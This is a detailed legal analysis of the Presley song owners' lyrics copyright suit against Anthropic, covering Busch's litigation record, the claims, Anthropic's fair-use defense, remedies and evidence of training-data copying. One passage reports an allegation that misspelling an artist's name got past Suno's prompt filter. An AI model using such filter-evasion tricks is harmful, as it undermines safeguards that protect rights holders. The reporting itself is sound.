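In April 2026, Judge Lee paused most work in the two Concord suits and the BMG case for about 90 days so that the parties could coordinate them. This moved the summary judgment hearing in the first suit from July 15 to October 21, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that she heard the arguments that day without ruling. Further argument followed on October 30. Chat GPT Is Eating the World had estimated that a decision might come about two months after the hearing and could easily slip into 2027.

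The judge also asked the parties whether she could rule before resolving disputes over who owns which songs. BMG's works overlap with those in both Concord suits, and Anthropic had warned that the plaintiffs might disagree about ownership. Warner Chappell's songs may also overlap with the Presley list, which could add to the ownership disputes.

The two Concord suits and the BMG case, all before Judge Lee, are related but not consolidated. Consolidation would combine them for some or all purposes. Each has its own complaint, and they were still on separate schedules in the autumn. None of the seven suits appears to have settled.

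The next fixed date is February 24, 2027, when Judge Lee is due to hear Anthropic's motion to dismiss part of BMG's case. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) explains that Anthropic is challenging the claims over removed credits and over output from models released after October 2023. Anthropic argues that all six of BMG's examples of output come from an investigator's 2023 statement in the first Concord suit, and so cannot support a claim about newer models. Anthropic is not challenging BMG's claim over training in this motion, so that claim will continue whatever she decides.

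No trial date is known for any of the seven suits. In April, Judge Lee put off setting a new trial date for the first Concord suit, which is much further along than the rest.

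## Richard Busch and the song owners' argument

The song owners' lead lawyer is Richard Busch, a Nashville litigator who has represented songwriters, publishers and producers for more than 20 years. He made his name at the law firm King & Ballow and now works at Adams & Reese. Round Hill chose him for its own AI suits because it wanted a trial lawyer rather than a settlement negotiator, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*.

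### "Blurred Lines" and other cases

Busch's best-known case concerned "Blurred Lines", a 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams. He represented Marvin Gaye's family, who said the song copied Gaye's 1977 song "Got to Give It Up". In 2015 a Los Angeles jury awarded the family about $7.4 million. The trial judge cut the award to about $5.3 million but also gave them half of the song's future publishing income.

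In 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment against Thicke and Williams by two votes to one. It cleared the record companies and the rapper T.I., who performed on the record. The dissenting judge, Jacqueline Nguyen, thought the two songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that the verdict let the family own a musical style.

That dispute, like the Presley case, was about compositions. Gaye's song predated the current Copyright Act, which took effect in 1978, so the trial judge limited the family's claim to the sheet music on file at the Copyright Office, and the jury never heard Gaye's recording. The Presley songs also predate the Act, but the same limit would do little to weaken their owners' case, which is about lyrics.

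The "Blurred Lines" precedent probably helps Busch less than its fame suggests. That dispute was over whether the songs were similar enough to infringe. The Presley case depends more on proof of copying and on fair use, because anyone can see whether a lyric matches the original word for word. Fair use played no part in the Ninth Circuit's decision. The precedent could matter more for rewritten lyrics that keep a song's structure but change its words.

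Busch has argued before that a new way of using music requires a license or a bigger payment. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), he persuaded the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee that sampling even a couple of seconds of a recording required permission. The Ninth Circuit rejected that rule in 2016. In *F.B.T. Productions v. Aftermath Records* (2010), he represented Eminem's early producers, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that their contract entitled them to a much larger share of download income.

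Busch doesn't always win. In 2024 a Tennessee judge rejected a claim he brought against Spotify for Eminem's publisher, Eight Mile Style. She thought that Spotify had handled its licensing badly, but that the publisher had let the problem continue when it could have fixed it.

### Six suits in three months

Between August 17 and November 6, 2026, Busch filed at least six suits against AI companies, all in the Northern District of California, with three against Anthropic and three against Suno. One of the Suno plaintiffs is Gerencia 360 Music, a California company specializing in Regional Mexican music. Gerencia and Round Hill also sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells web-scraping tools, alleging that it helped Suno collect music.

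| Filed | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 17 | Round Hill | Anthropic | 500 |
| Aug. 17 | Round Hill | Suno, Bright Data | The same 500 |
| Aug. 31 | Gerencia | Suno, Bright Data | 444, plus 730 unregistered works |
| Oct. 21 | Reservoir | Anthropic | 853 |
| Oct. 23 | The Presley song owners | Anthropic | 274 |
| Nov. 6 | Elvis Presley Enterprises and the Raleigh plaintiffs | Suno | 859 |

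Eminem's publisher sued Suno around the same time, according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026). It is unclear whether Busch has a role in that case.

Busch's complaints reuse a good deal of material, including the same three main claims. In the Presley complaint, he accuses Anthropic of infringement "at a scale never seen before". Less than eight weeks earlier, in Gerencia's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), he had accused Suno and Bright Data of infringement "at a scale heretofore unseen". The Presley complaint also quotes a reply from Claude that Round Hill had quoted in August as a comment on three of its own songs.

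The October suit therefore relied on an existing legal theory, but its plaintiffs were new and their claim was narrower. Round Hill described its list of songs as a sample and planned to add thousands more, whereas the Presley owners sought a fixed sum for a fixed list. They also have the advantage of a famous name, and a jury is likely to know "All Shook Up". Kreps calls the case one of the first major suits by an artist's estate against an AI company, although the plaintiffs are a mix of rights holders.

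The November suit goes further because Suno generates sound. The plaintiffs say its users can produce vocals like Presley's, in violation of the ELVIS Act. Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that they submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. Suno responded that it does not allow prompts for specific artists or songs and works with outside companies to screen uploads. Busch had already alleged in Gerencia's complaint that misspelling Reba McEntire's name was enough to get past those safeguards.

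### Busch's effort to keep his cases together

In August, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to treat Round Hill's suit as related to the Concord and BMG cases. It argued in its *Admin. Mot. to Consider if Cases Should Be Related* (2026) that all of the cases arose from its alleged use of lyrics as training data. Busch opposed the request, writing in his filing for Round Hill Music (2026) that Round Hill's suits against Anthropic and Suno made "virtually the same allegations" and belonged together.

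He had some good points. Both suits involve the same songs and use James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)" as an example of copied output. The first Concord suit had already reached summary judgment, so Round Hill could not share much of its discovery. Judge Lee had also declined to treat *Bartz* as related to the first Concord suit, even though Anthropic was the defendant in both.

Busch might make the same argument to keep the Presley case away from Judge Lee, but that argument would be harder to make here. The two Presley suits were filed two weeks apart and list different numbers of works, and only the one against Suno includes claims over Presley's voice.

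Treating the two companies alike also has a drawback. Suno makes finished songs that people could play instead of existing ones, while Claude returns text and does many things unrelated to music. A judge could accept that Suno competes with the Presley catalog but doubt that Claude does.

### From exclusive rights to lost license fees

The song owners start from their exclusive rights, which include the right to refuse permission. In Gerencia's complaint, Busch cites *Fox Film v. Doyal* (1932) for this point. The Supreme Court said in that case that a copyright owner may decline to license a work and keep others from using it. If that is right, the song owners can prove infringement without showing that they would have licensed the lyrics to Anthropic or that they lost any sales.

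They then argue that Anthropic copied the words repeatedly, when it collected them from websites and pirated books, stored them in the central library, and trained Claude, and when Claude reproduced them for users. In the Gerencia case, Busch divides Suno's conduct in much the same way and argues that each step was a separate violation.

On this view, Anthropic needed a license or a valid defense at every stage, and the song owners need to win on only one. If a court decided that Anthropic could train on a lyric but could not keep a permanent copy of it, the song owners could still recover a full statutory award for that song, because the award is per work, not per copy.

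Busch also treats new versions of Claude as new copying. Round Hill's complaint names four models that Anthropic released in June and July 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. Copyright claims have a three-year limit, but a song owner who sued too late over the original download might still be in time to sue over a recent model. This argument works only if Anthropic copied the lyric again to make that model, or if the model itself contains a copy.

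The song owners also argue that Anthropic could have paid to use the lyrics. Lyrics websites and streaming services license lyrics from publishers. Gerencia, for example, says it licenses lyrics to a website that must display each song's title and writers. A website may therefore be paying for lyrics that anyone can read there for free.

There is less evidence of a market for lyrics as AI training data. Round Hill names seven businesses in its complaints as proof of a working market, including ElevenLabs, Soundverse and GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses through a service called PLAI. Most deal in music, sound or video rather than text. PLAI launched less than a month before Round Hill sued, and GEMA describes it as a service for tools that help people make music. Suno's deals with Warner Music and BMG are better evidence that music companies will license to AI developers, but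 a company that generates music needs different rights from one that trains on words. A deal in which a text chatbot's maker paid for lyrics would help the song owners much more.

Finally, they say that Anthropic used the lyrics to build a commercial product that can substitute for the originals. Someone who gets a lyric from Claude has less reason to visit a licensed site. Someone who asks for a new version gets what the song owners call an "unlicensed derivative work". Each lost visit is worth very little, so the fee Anthropic did not pay is likely to matter more.

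Busch often puts this in terms of fairness. When he sued for Round Hill, he contrasted Anthropic's valuation of more than a trillion dollars with songwriters who "have received nothing", according to Music Week's *Round Hill Music sues Suno and Anthropic in the US*. The valuation is good evidence that Anthropic used the lyrics commercially, if it used them, but it doesn't show how much the 274 songs contributed to the company's success.

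To answer the fair use defense, Busch relies heavily on the part of *Bartz* that went against Anthropic. Complete Music Update's *Round Hill joins the AI lawsuit party, targets Suno and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his argument that the purpose of a permanent stockpile is "acquisitive rather than transformative". He needs a different argument for training, because Anthropic won that part of *Bartz*.

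### Infringement "at a scale never seen before"

The song owners do not need to prove this charge to win. If Anthropic unlawfully copied the lyrics of the 274 songs, it infringed their copyrights, whether or not it also copied millions of other texts. The charge mainly supports their claim that the infringement was willful.

A company that collects popular songs in bulk must know that most of them are under copyright. The song owners add that Claude continued to infringe after publishers had sued Anthropic and the company had introduced guardrails. These facts could suggest that the infringement was willful, but a company can know that a song is under copyright without knowing that its copying is illegal. Since June 2025, Anthropic has been able to cite *Bartz* in defense of training but not of downloads from pirate sites, so willfulness should be easier to prove for the downloads.

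Round Hill offers more specific evidence from a collection of human feedback that Anthropic published in 2022. In one exchange, a user asked Claude for a short story based on the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby". Claude wrote one, and it was rated above a reply that directed the user to an article on writing from song lyrics. Round Hill concludes that Anthropic deliberately trained Claude to infringe. One exchange is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Round Hill does not own the song.

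With the charge of unprecedented scale, Busch also anticipates the objection that nobody could license all the text a language model needs. He replies that the AI companies chose to work at that scale and have the money to pay for it. In the Gerencia complaint, he adds that developers could train on material that nobody owns, including American works from before 1931. A model trained only on such old text would be a poor substitute for Claude, but Anthropic could have left out modern song lyrics or licensed them from a fairly small number of publishers.

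Emphasizing how much text Anthropic used could backfire, because the more it used, the less any one lyric is likely to have mattered, and the easier it is to argue that the company wanted general patterns of language rather than particular songs.

The same complaint quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) that fair use presupposes good faith. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), however, the Court doubted that bad faith has any role in deciding fair use. Busch's accusations of theft may therefore do more to persuade a jury to award high damages than to defeat the fair use defense.

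Busch has also tried to use Anthropic's own words against it. Round Hill's complaint quotes Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, who described illicit "distillation" (training one AI model on another's output) as "IP theft". The remark is awkward for Anthropic, but it was about a competitor's conduct and does not settle the question of fair use.

### Support from publishers and songwriters

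Music trade groups have also sided with song owners in the wider dispute. While the first Concord suit was still in Tennessee, the National Music Publishers' Association, Songwriters of North America, the Recording Industry Association of America and other groups asked to file a brief as outside parties. Anthropic opposed the request, according to Justia. In comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, the publishers' association argued that AI companies need permission to train on songs and can get it through ordinary licensing. It opposed a compulsory license, which would require owners to allow the use at a set price.

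The association represents publishers that are suing Anthropic, so it is not neutral. Songwriters have their own stake in the outcome, because their contracts may determine how much of any settlement they receive. Round Hill's chief executive, Josh Gruss, said he would not accept a resolution that deprived songwriters and artists of their share.

### Orders the song owners want besides money

The song owners want a permanent injunction against further infringement. Even if they win, the judge could refuse to grant one. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), they must show that they have suffered irreparable harm, that money would not be enough, that an injunction would be fair to both sides, and that it would not harm the public interest.

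Their evidence about licensing could weaken their case for an injunction. If Anthropic could have bought a license, a judge may decide that paying for one now would make up for the harm. But Busch's statement that his clients are "deeply protective of these iconic songs" supports the view that they care about control as well as income. The publishers in the first Concord suit have already lost a request for a preliminary injunction, which would have applied while the case was pending. Loeb & Loeb report that the court found it too broad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm. The Presley owners would be asking after a trial, with a fuller record, but they would do well to ask for something specific, such as better filters against their lyrics.

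The song owners also want an accounting of the training materials. In the Gerencia case, Busch asked for a full account of the defendants' training data, scraping and datasets involving the company's works. Discovery should give the Presley owners much of this information before trial, though Anthropic would probably ask the court to keep some of it confidential.

The most far-reaching request is that the court order unauthorized copies destroyed, which Section 503 of the copyright title allows as part of a final judgment. Round Hill and Gerencia expressly asked for the order to cover copies in "model weights". If Claude itself contains copies of their songs, as the Presley owners argue, a court could order its weights destroyed too.

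Section 503 also covers items such as printing plates, molds, film negatives and other "articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced". The song owners could argue that a model able to reproduce a lyric is a modern equivalent, even if its weights are not a copy. That reading is plausible, but the court would still have discretion to refuse the remedy.

It would have good reasons to do so. Engineers can delete a lyric from a dataset, but they can't easily remove one from a trained model without affecting anything else. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded and the copies made from them, but not its models. Anthropic could fairly easily carry out a similar order for the stored Presley lyrics, but retraining Claude without them would probably cost far more than the $48.6 million the song owners are seeking.

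## Anthropic's defense

Anthropic has said very little about the Presley case beyond telling NBC News that it disagrees with the claims and will defend the case fully. As of early November 2026, it appears not to have filed a response in court. The defense described below comes from the other lyrics cases, mainly two briefs in the first Concord suit. On April 20, 2026, Anthropic opposed the publishers' motion for summary judgment and asked the judge to rule in its favor instead. The publishers answered on August 17, and Anthropic replied on September 8.

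Most of these arguments concern how Anthropic trained Claude, so the company can reuse them against any owner of lyrics. They don't address the Presley complaint's claims over pirated books and access barriers, which the first Concord suit doesn't include.

### Lyrics as a byproduct

Anthropic says it never set out to collect lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), it argues that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the internet, and that lyrics were a tiny fraction of what it gathered. MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "What matters is having a large and diverse set of materials." On this view, any single text makes little difference to the model.

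Anthropic says it gathered hundreds of billions of words, and the Presley lyrics would be a very small share of them. If the 274 lyrics average 200 words each, they total about 55,000 words, or roughly one word in 3.6 million of a 200-billion-word collection. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, but even with 100 copies of every song, the share would be about one word in 36,000.

The lyrics' small share of the training text does not help Anthropic on the third fair use factor, the amount taken, because if Anthropic copied a lyric at all, it probably copied the whole thing. The small share helps more on the first factor, the purpose of the use, because a company building a lyrics service would hardly need hundreds of billions of words.

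The argument is also weaker against some of the Presley owners' allegations. Anthropic's description of public text fits lyrics on open web pages, but not pages behind a paywall or songbooks on Library Genesis. Anthropic could say that it downloaded the pirated books in bulk without picking out the songbooks. That would explain how it got the lyrics, but it would not show that Anthropic was entitled to take them from a pirate site.

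### What training takes from a lyric

Anthropic calls its use of lyrics transformative. It told the court it used them to "help Claude understand human language", according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. Law360 reports that Anthropic also compared Claude's training to how people read and absorb the themes of different works.

The comparison rests on a claim about what a model takes from its training text. In comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, Anthropic described training as a statistical analysis of how words and concepts relate to one another. A model trained on "Return to Sender", for example, might learn which words tend to follow "return to", how a chorus repeats, or which words rhyme. Copyright protects the particular words of the song but not those patterns, and Anthropic says it copied the words only as a step toward building something else. The Ninth Circuit accepted a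 similar argument in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), where a game company had copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console.

The argument is least convincing for lyrics that Claude has memorized, because the model has kept more than general patterns from them. The comparison with human readers is also limited, because a developer has to copy a text before training on it, while a person can learn from a song without copying it.

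Anthropic also relies on *Bartz* and on *Kadrey v. Meta*, another June 2025 decision, in which a different California judge ruled for Meta in a suit by book authors. The publishers respond that the courts in those cases found no infringing output and too little evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

### The publishers' reply: no need, no justification

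The publishers' best reply to the byproduct argument is that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, it had no justification for copying them.

The owners rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine for an issue about Prince, and Goldsmith licensed her own photographs for much the same purpose. The Court held that the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, favored Goldsmith, partly because the foundation had no strong reason to use her photograph in particular. Copying is easier to justify when the new work needs the original, as a parody of a song does, than when it only saves effort.

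The publishers add that Claude's value for coding or drug research is unrelated to lyrics. They say Anthropic copied whole lyrics so that Claude could produce exact copies, derivative versions and machine-made substitutes.

Anthropic replied in September that the publishers were treating training and output as a single use, when *Warhol* requires a court to assess them separately. It said it could not have trained Claude to reproduce lyrics, because lyrics are free online and Claude has guardrails against giving them out. Anthropic also argues that it needed the collection as a whole, even if it could have done without any one text in it.

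That answer is reasonable up to a point. Anthropic could have done without almost any single web page, so the publishers' test, applied strictly, would defeat its defense for nearly everything it collected, and a judge might hesitate to go that far. But lyrics are a recognizable kind of text, and Anthropic built guardrails meant to keep them out of Claude's replies, so the judge could ask why it did not also try to keep them out of the training data.

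The publishers argue both that Anthropic did not need their lyrics and that it copied them so that Claude could reproduce them. They may argue these points in the alternative, but evidence for the second would undercut the first.

### Market harm and licensing

Anthropic says the publishers cannot claim a market for training licenses. It argues that every fair use case involves a fee the defendant didn't pay, so if a court counted that fee as market harm, the fourth fair use factor would always favor the owner.

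When it opposed a preliminary injunction in the first Concord suit, Anthropic also argued that it could not have licensed enough text to train a model like Claude at any price. This argument is more persuasive for the web as a whole than for lyrics, since a music publisher can license thousands of songs in one deal.

Anthropic cites a statement by Universal as evidence that the publishers have not suffered. In March 2026, Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Royalty dilution is the loss an owner suffers when AI-generated songs take a share of the money that streaming services divide among rights holders.

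The statement is awkward for Universal but limited as evidence. A loss can be real and still be immaterial to a company of Universal's size, and the fourth factor also covers potential harm. The publishers say they need to show only that harm would be likely if the practice became widespread, and they cite AI-generated songs crowding streaming platforms and charts. The statement would carry even less weight in the Presley case because Universal is not a plaintiff there.

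Anthropic also cites an expert's analysis finding that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. If the analysis is sound, it is good evidence against the song owners' claim that Claude replaces visits to licensed lyrics sites, but it does not address their complaint that Anthropic should have paid a license fee.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief

In April 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital civil liberties group, submitted a brief supporting Anthropic in the first Concord suit. The foundation compares Claude to the videotape recorder. Film studios said home recording would ruin them, but in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, which made the recorders, and a video rental market then grew around the technology. The foundation says Claude is also a general-purpose tool, and that Congress should decide whether it needs new rules.

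Much of the brief attacks the royalty dilution theory. Copyright protects the original expression in a song but not its style or ideas, so a new song that borrows only the style is lawful competition, however many listeners it attracts. The foundation also argues that the court should examine Anthropic's copying of lyrics to build Claude, and that the publishers are wrong to focus on songs that other people later write with it.

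The foundation says it would be "virtually impossible" to find and pay the owners of all the web pages in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive. The archive contains more than 9.5 petabytes of data, and developers used it to build at least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023, according to a study that the brief cites. The foundation also argues that a licensing requirement would leave AI development to the few companies that could afford the deals. Anthropic is presumably one of those companies, so this is a better argument for protecting smaller developers than for excusing Anthropic.

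Parts of the brief could even help the Presley owners. The foundation accepts that a court may consider harm to the market for derivative versions of a lyric, such as a rap version that uses the same words. The rewritten lyrics that the Presley owners complain about may count as derivative versions, depending on how many of the original words Claude keeps. The foundation also suggests in a footnote that AI companies' guardrails may block lawful uses, although Anthropic relies on its guardrails in its defense.

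Anthropic's other supporters include a group of copyright law professors and several technology trade groups, according to the list of briefs in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. The blog's author, who also comments on these cases, discloses having taken part in the professors' brief. Eight music organizations and four groups representing publishers, news media and authors filed briefs opposing Anthropic.

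### Who causes a lyric to appear

Anthropic defends Claude's output differently, arguing that the person who asks for a lyric makes the copy and is therefore the direct infringer. The Ninth Circuit requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant itself caused the copying, which lawyers call volitional conduct. The owner of a copy shop, for example, does not usually infringe directly when a customer photocopies a songbook on a self-service machine.

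The comparison is imperfect because the customer in it brings the songbook, whereas someone using Claude may type only a song's title and get the lyrics from a model that Anthropic trained and runs.

Anthropic also says the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. An owner cannot infringe its own copyright, so Anthropic can argue that a lyric sent to the owner's investigator is not an infringing copy. The investigator's results would still be evidence of what Claude gives other users who enter the same prompts.

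Finally, Anthropic points to its guardrails, which its expert calls "extremely effective" in their current form. Music Business Worldwide reports that a court-approved agreement has required the company to maintain them since January 2025. But the publishers argue that the guardrails show that Anthropic controls what Claude produces, and so acts with volition. The more effective the guardrails are, the harder it is for Anthropic to argue that users alone determine Claude's output.

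Who makes the copy became more important in April, when the publishers dropped their secondary infringement claims from the first suit. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) prevents them from bringing the same claims again. If Judge Lee decides that users make the copies, the publishers will have no infringement claim over Claude's output left in that suit. The Presley owners would have the same problem, because they never claimed secondary infringement, but their claims over collection, storage and training would be unaffected.

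### What Anthropic is likely to attack first

In its early motions to dismiss the publishers' lawsuits, Anthropic has asked the judge to throw out only some of the claims and leave others for later.

| Suit | What Anthropic asked the court to dismiss | What it left alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Concord, original complaint | Secondary infringement; removed credits | Direct infringement | Granted in March 2025, with leave to amend |
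| First Concord, amended complaint | Secondary infringement; removed credits | Direct infringement | Denied in October 2025 |
| Second Concord, motion of August 3, 2026 | Infringement through output; removed credits | Training; torrenting | Some claims dismissed on November 4, with leave to amend |
| BMG, motion of October 13, 2026 | Infringement through output of models released after October 2023; removed credits | Training | Hearing on February 24, 2027 |

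The claim over removed credits appears in every row of the table, so Anthropic will most likely challenge Count III, the Presley owners' version of that claim, first. In the second Concord suit, Anthropic argued that the law covers removing credits only from a complete work, meaning the full composition, and that the publishers never alleged Anthropic had their full compositions. It could make the same argument about a Presley lyric it found without the music.

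Anthropic also cites *Doe v. GitHub*, in which the Ninth Circuit on September 16, 2026, upheld the dismissal of similar claims over an AI coding model. Anthropic brought the decision to Judge Lee's attention the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

Anthropic will probably next challenge the part of Count I that concerns Claude's replies. It complained that the publishers in the second Concord suit "had years to develop their evidence" but did not give one example of an infringing output, according to MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case* (2026). Anthropic said that BMG's examples were too old to support a claim over newer models. To avoid both objections, the Presley owners need examples from recent versions of Claude that match their own songs. If they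 have examples for only a few of the 274, Anthropic may ask the judge to dismiss the output claim for the rest.

The publishers called Anthropic's objections in the second Concord suit "thin challenges", according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. The November 4 ruling suggests that Judge Lee took at least some of them more seriously. But the publishers can try again, and their rewritten claims survived in the first Concord suit. Loeb & Loeb report that Judge Lee found it plausible that Anthropic had knowingly let Claude reproduce lyrics and had chosen algorithms that removed the credits.

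Anthropic's defense to Count II is harder to predict because none of the four earlier motions involved access barriers, and Anthropic had not yet responded to Reservoir's similar claim. Anthropic will probably ask which barriers it allegedly bypassed and how, because the song owners have not yet seen its records.

Anthropic will probably not challenge the claim over training at this stage, just as it did not in the other suits, because fair use usually depends on evidence available only through discovery. The same goes for the claim over the pirated books. Even if Anthropic won everything it was likely to ask for, the case would continue and most of the claim for money would remain. Counts II and III account for only about $7.5 million of the $48.6 million, and the infringement award is calculated per work.

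A partial motion would still help Anthropic. In most courts, it postpones the deadline for answering the whole complaint, so the company could wait months before admitting or denying that it trained Claude on the lyrics of the 274 songs. It could also narrow the case before discovery is fully under way.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, three days after the owners of the Presley songs sued, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its planned sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the company defended its acquisition and use of training data as fair use, but warned investors that the legal question is still new and that it could be liable for copyright infringement.

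A company selling shares has to disclose significant risks, and Anthropic's list runs to nearly 100 pages, so the warning is not an admission. Anthropic's defense of how it acquired the data is more notable, because the court in *Bartz* ruled against it on the pirated books and it later settled that case for $1.5 billion. The Presley owners are asking for at most about 3% of that sum. For investors, the larger risks are the publishers' claims for billions of dollars and any ruling that limits what Anthropic can use to train Claude.

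## Whether the 274 lyrics were copied and kept

Anthropic probably copied the lyrics of most of the 274 songs, because Presley's lyrics are widely available online and the company collected huge amounts of web text. But the public evidence does not yet show that any particular Presley lyric was used in a particular Claude training run. The song owners allege that Anthropic got the lyrics from four main sources: the web archive Common Crawl, a dataset called The Pile, lyrics and streaming sites, and pirated books from Library Genesis.

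### Common Crawl

Common Crawl uses software to save copies of web pages, which it publishes for anyone to download. A lyric enters the archive when the software saves a page that displays it, such as a fan site or a forum post. The song owners can search the archive's public index for a lyrics page's web address to see whether Common Crawl saved the page, and then read the saved text.

There is good evidence that Anthropic used Common Crawl. Amanda Askell and other Anthropic researchers reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that a heavily filtered version of it made up more than half of the ordinary text used to train a set of early research models. Those models came before Claude, but the publishers in the first Concord suit say Common Crawl was a source of the lyrics in Claude's training data, according to Music Business Worldwide.

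The inference that the Presley lyrics were in the part Anthropic used is strong for "Return to Sender", a hit whose words appear on many websites. It is weaker for "If You Think I Don't Need You", a minor song from the film *Viva Las Vegas*.

### The Pile and its YouTube subtitles

The Pile is a collection of text for training language models. The research group EleutherAI has given it away since 2020, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) notes. It combines 22 smaller datasets, including a selection from Common Crawl, a pirated book collection called Books3, and YouTube Subtitles, which holds the captions of about 170,000 videos. Captions for a music video or filmed concert may contain a complete lyric. The publishers make this point about their own songs in the second Concord suit, according to PPC Land's *Music publishers sue Anthropic for 3 billion over pirated songs*.

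Popular AI reports that the Presley owners point to a YouTube subtitles dataset in The Pile that reportedly contains some of the songs on their list. Anyone with a copy of The Pile can check whether the songs are there. Anthropic confirmed to the news site Proof News in July 2024 that it had used The Pile to train Claude.

However, a developer can use only parts of The Pile. Askell and colleagues took most of their smaller sources from it. They named Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange among the smaller sources but did not mention YouTube Subtitles. The song owners still need evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on the subtitles.

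### Lyrics sites and streaming services

Anthropic also collects web pages with its own crawler. The song owners allege that the company took lyrics from licensed lyrics sites and streaming services. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell make a similar allegation in their suit and name two licensed providers, Musixmatch and LyricFind.

Lyrics sites are a likely source because they usually show a song's full lyrics on one page. Streaming services are less likely because many show lyrics only inside their players, a few lines at a time as the song plays.

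Anthropic says it needed essentially all public web text, so it is hard to believe that it avoided every lyrics site. The claim that it copied the 274 lyrics from particular sites is still an allegation. Websites often log each visitor's internet address and the name a crawler sends, so the song owners could test the claim without relying on Anthropic by subpoenaing those logs, although a site may have deleted the older ones. Whether the crawler got past a login or paywall is a separate question, for Count II.

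### Pirated books

Unlike the web routes, the downloads of pirated books are well documented, but it is much less clear that the books contained Presley's songs.

Judge William Alsup described Mann's June 2021 download from Library Genesis in his *Bartz* ruling, the *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He also found that Mann had downloaded Books3, a Library of 196,640 books, earlier that year, and that Anthropic downloaded at least two million copies of books from Pirate Library Mirror, another shadow library, in July 2022. The evidence for these downloads is strong, but the song owners may have to prove them again because *Bartz* ended in a settlement.

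A Presley songbook could contain dozens of complete lyrics, while a biography might quote only a few lines. The publishers told the court that Library Genesis had more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). Presley songbooks were plausibly among them, but the publishers' claim does not show that Anthropic downloaded one.

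The pirated books may contain far fewer of the songs than the web does, judging by the publishers' second suit. Based on the totals in PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026), the publishers listed about 29 works for training and output for every work they listed as being in the pirated books. At that rate, only nine or ten of the 274 Presley songs would be in the books. The true number could be much higher, because publishers have issued many Presley songbooks.

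The song owners can also check the list of nearly 500,000 books that the *Bartz* settlement covers. If a Presley songbook is on it, that would be strong evidence that Anthropic had downloaded the book. Its absence would show little, since the settlement excludes books without a standard identifying number and books that their owners did not register in time.

Even a downloaded songbook may have contributed nothing to Claude's training. Sheet music splits words into syllables beneath the notes ("re-turn to send-er"), and some scans are images without machine-readable text. Judge Alsup also found that Anthropic trained on only parts of the Library Genesis collection. From 2024 onward, the company bought and scanned millions of printed books, which could also have included a Presley songbook.

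### "Return to Sender" from dataset to training run

If the song owners found the words of "Return to Sender" in YouTube Subtitles, they would still need evidence to connect that text to Claude and to show that Anthropic kept it.

| Step | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The lyric is in a public dataset | A search of the dataset for a distinctive line | Anyone with a copy |
| Anthropic obtained that dataset | Download records and public statements | Mostly Anthropic |
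| The lyric survived filtering and removal of duplicates | The cleaned files, or the filtering program and its settings | Anthropic |
| A particular Claude model trained on it | The list of datasets used for that model, and training logs | Anthropic |
| Anthropic kept a copy afterwards | Storage records, file dates and deletion logs | Anthropic |

The third step matters because some common filters can remove lyrics. When Google researchers built C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and most lines of a lyric don't. Other developers remove pages on which many lines repeat, which can exclude a song with a long chorus. The song owners will need Anthropic's filter settings to know whether either problem arose. Removing duplicates matters less because it normally leaves one copy of a text.

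The best evidence for the fourth step may be a spreadsheet that Anthropic gave the authors in *Bartz*. It showed the "data mixes" for various models, meaning the datasets combined to train each one. Anthropic demanded the spreadsheet back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when Judge Alsup ruled that June. The Presley owners should ask for the same information about every version of Claude. A data mix may include only part of a dataset, so they would also need to check that the part used contained the lyric.

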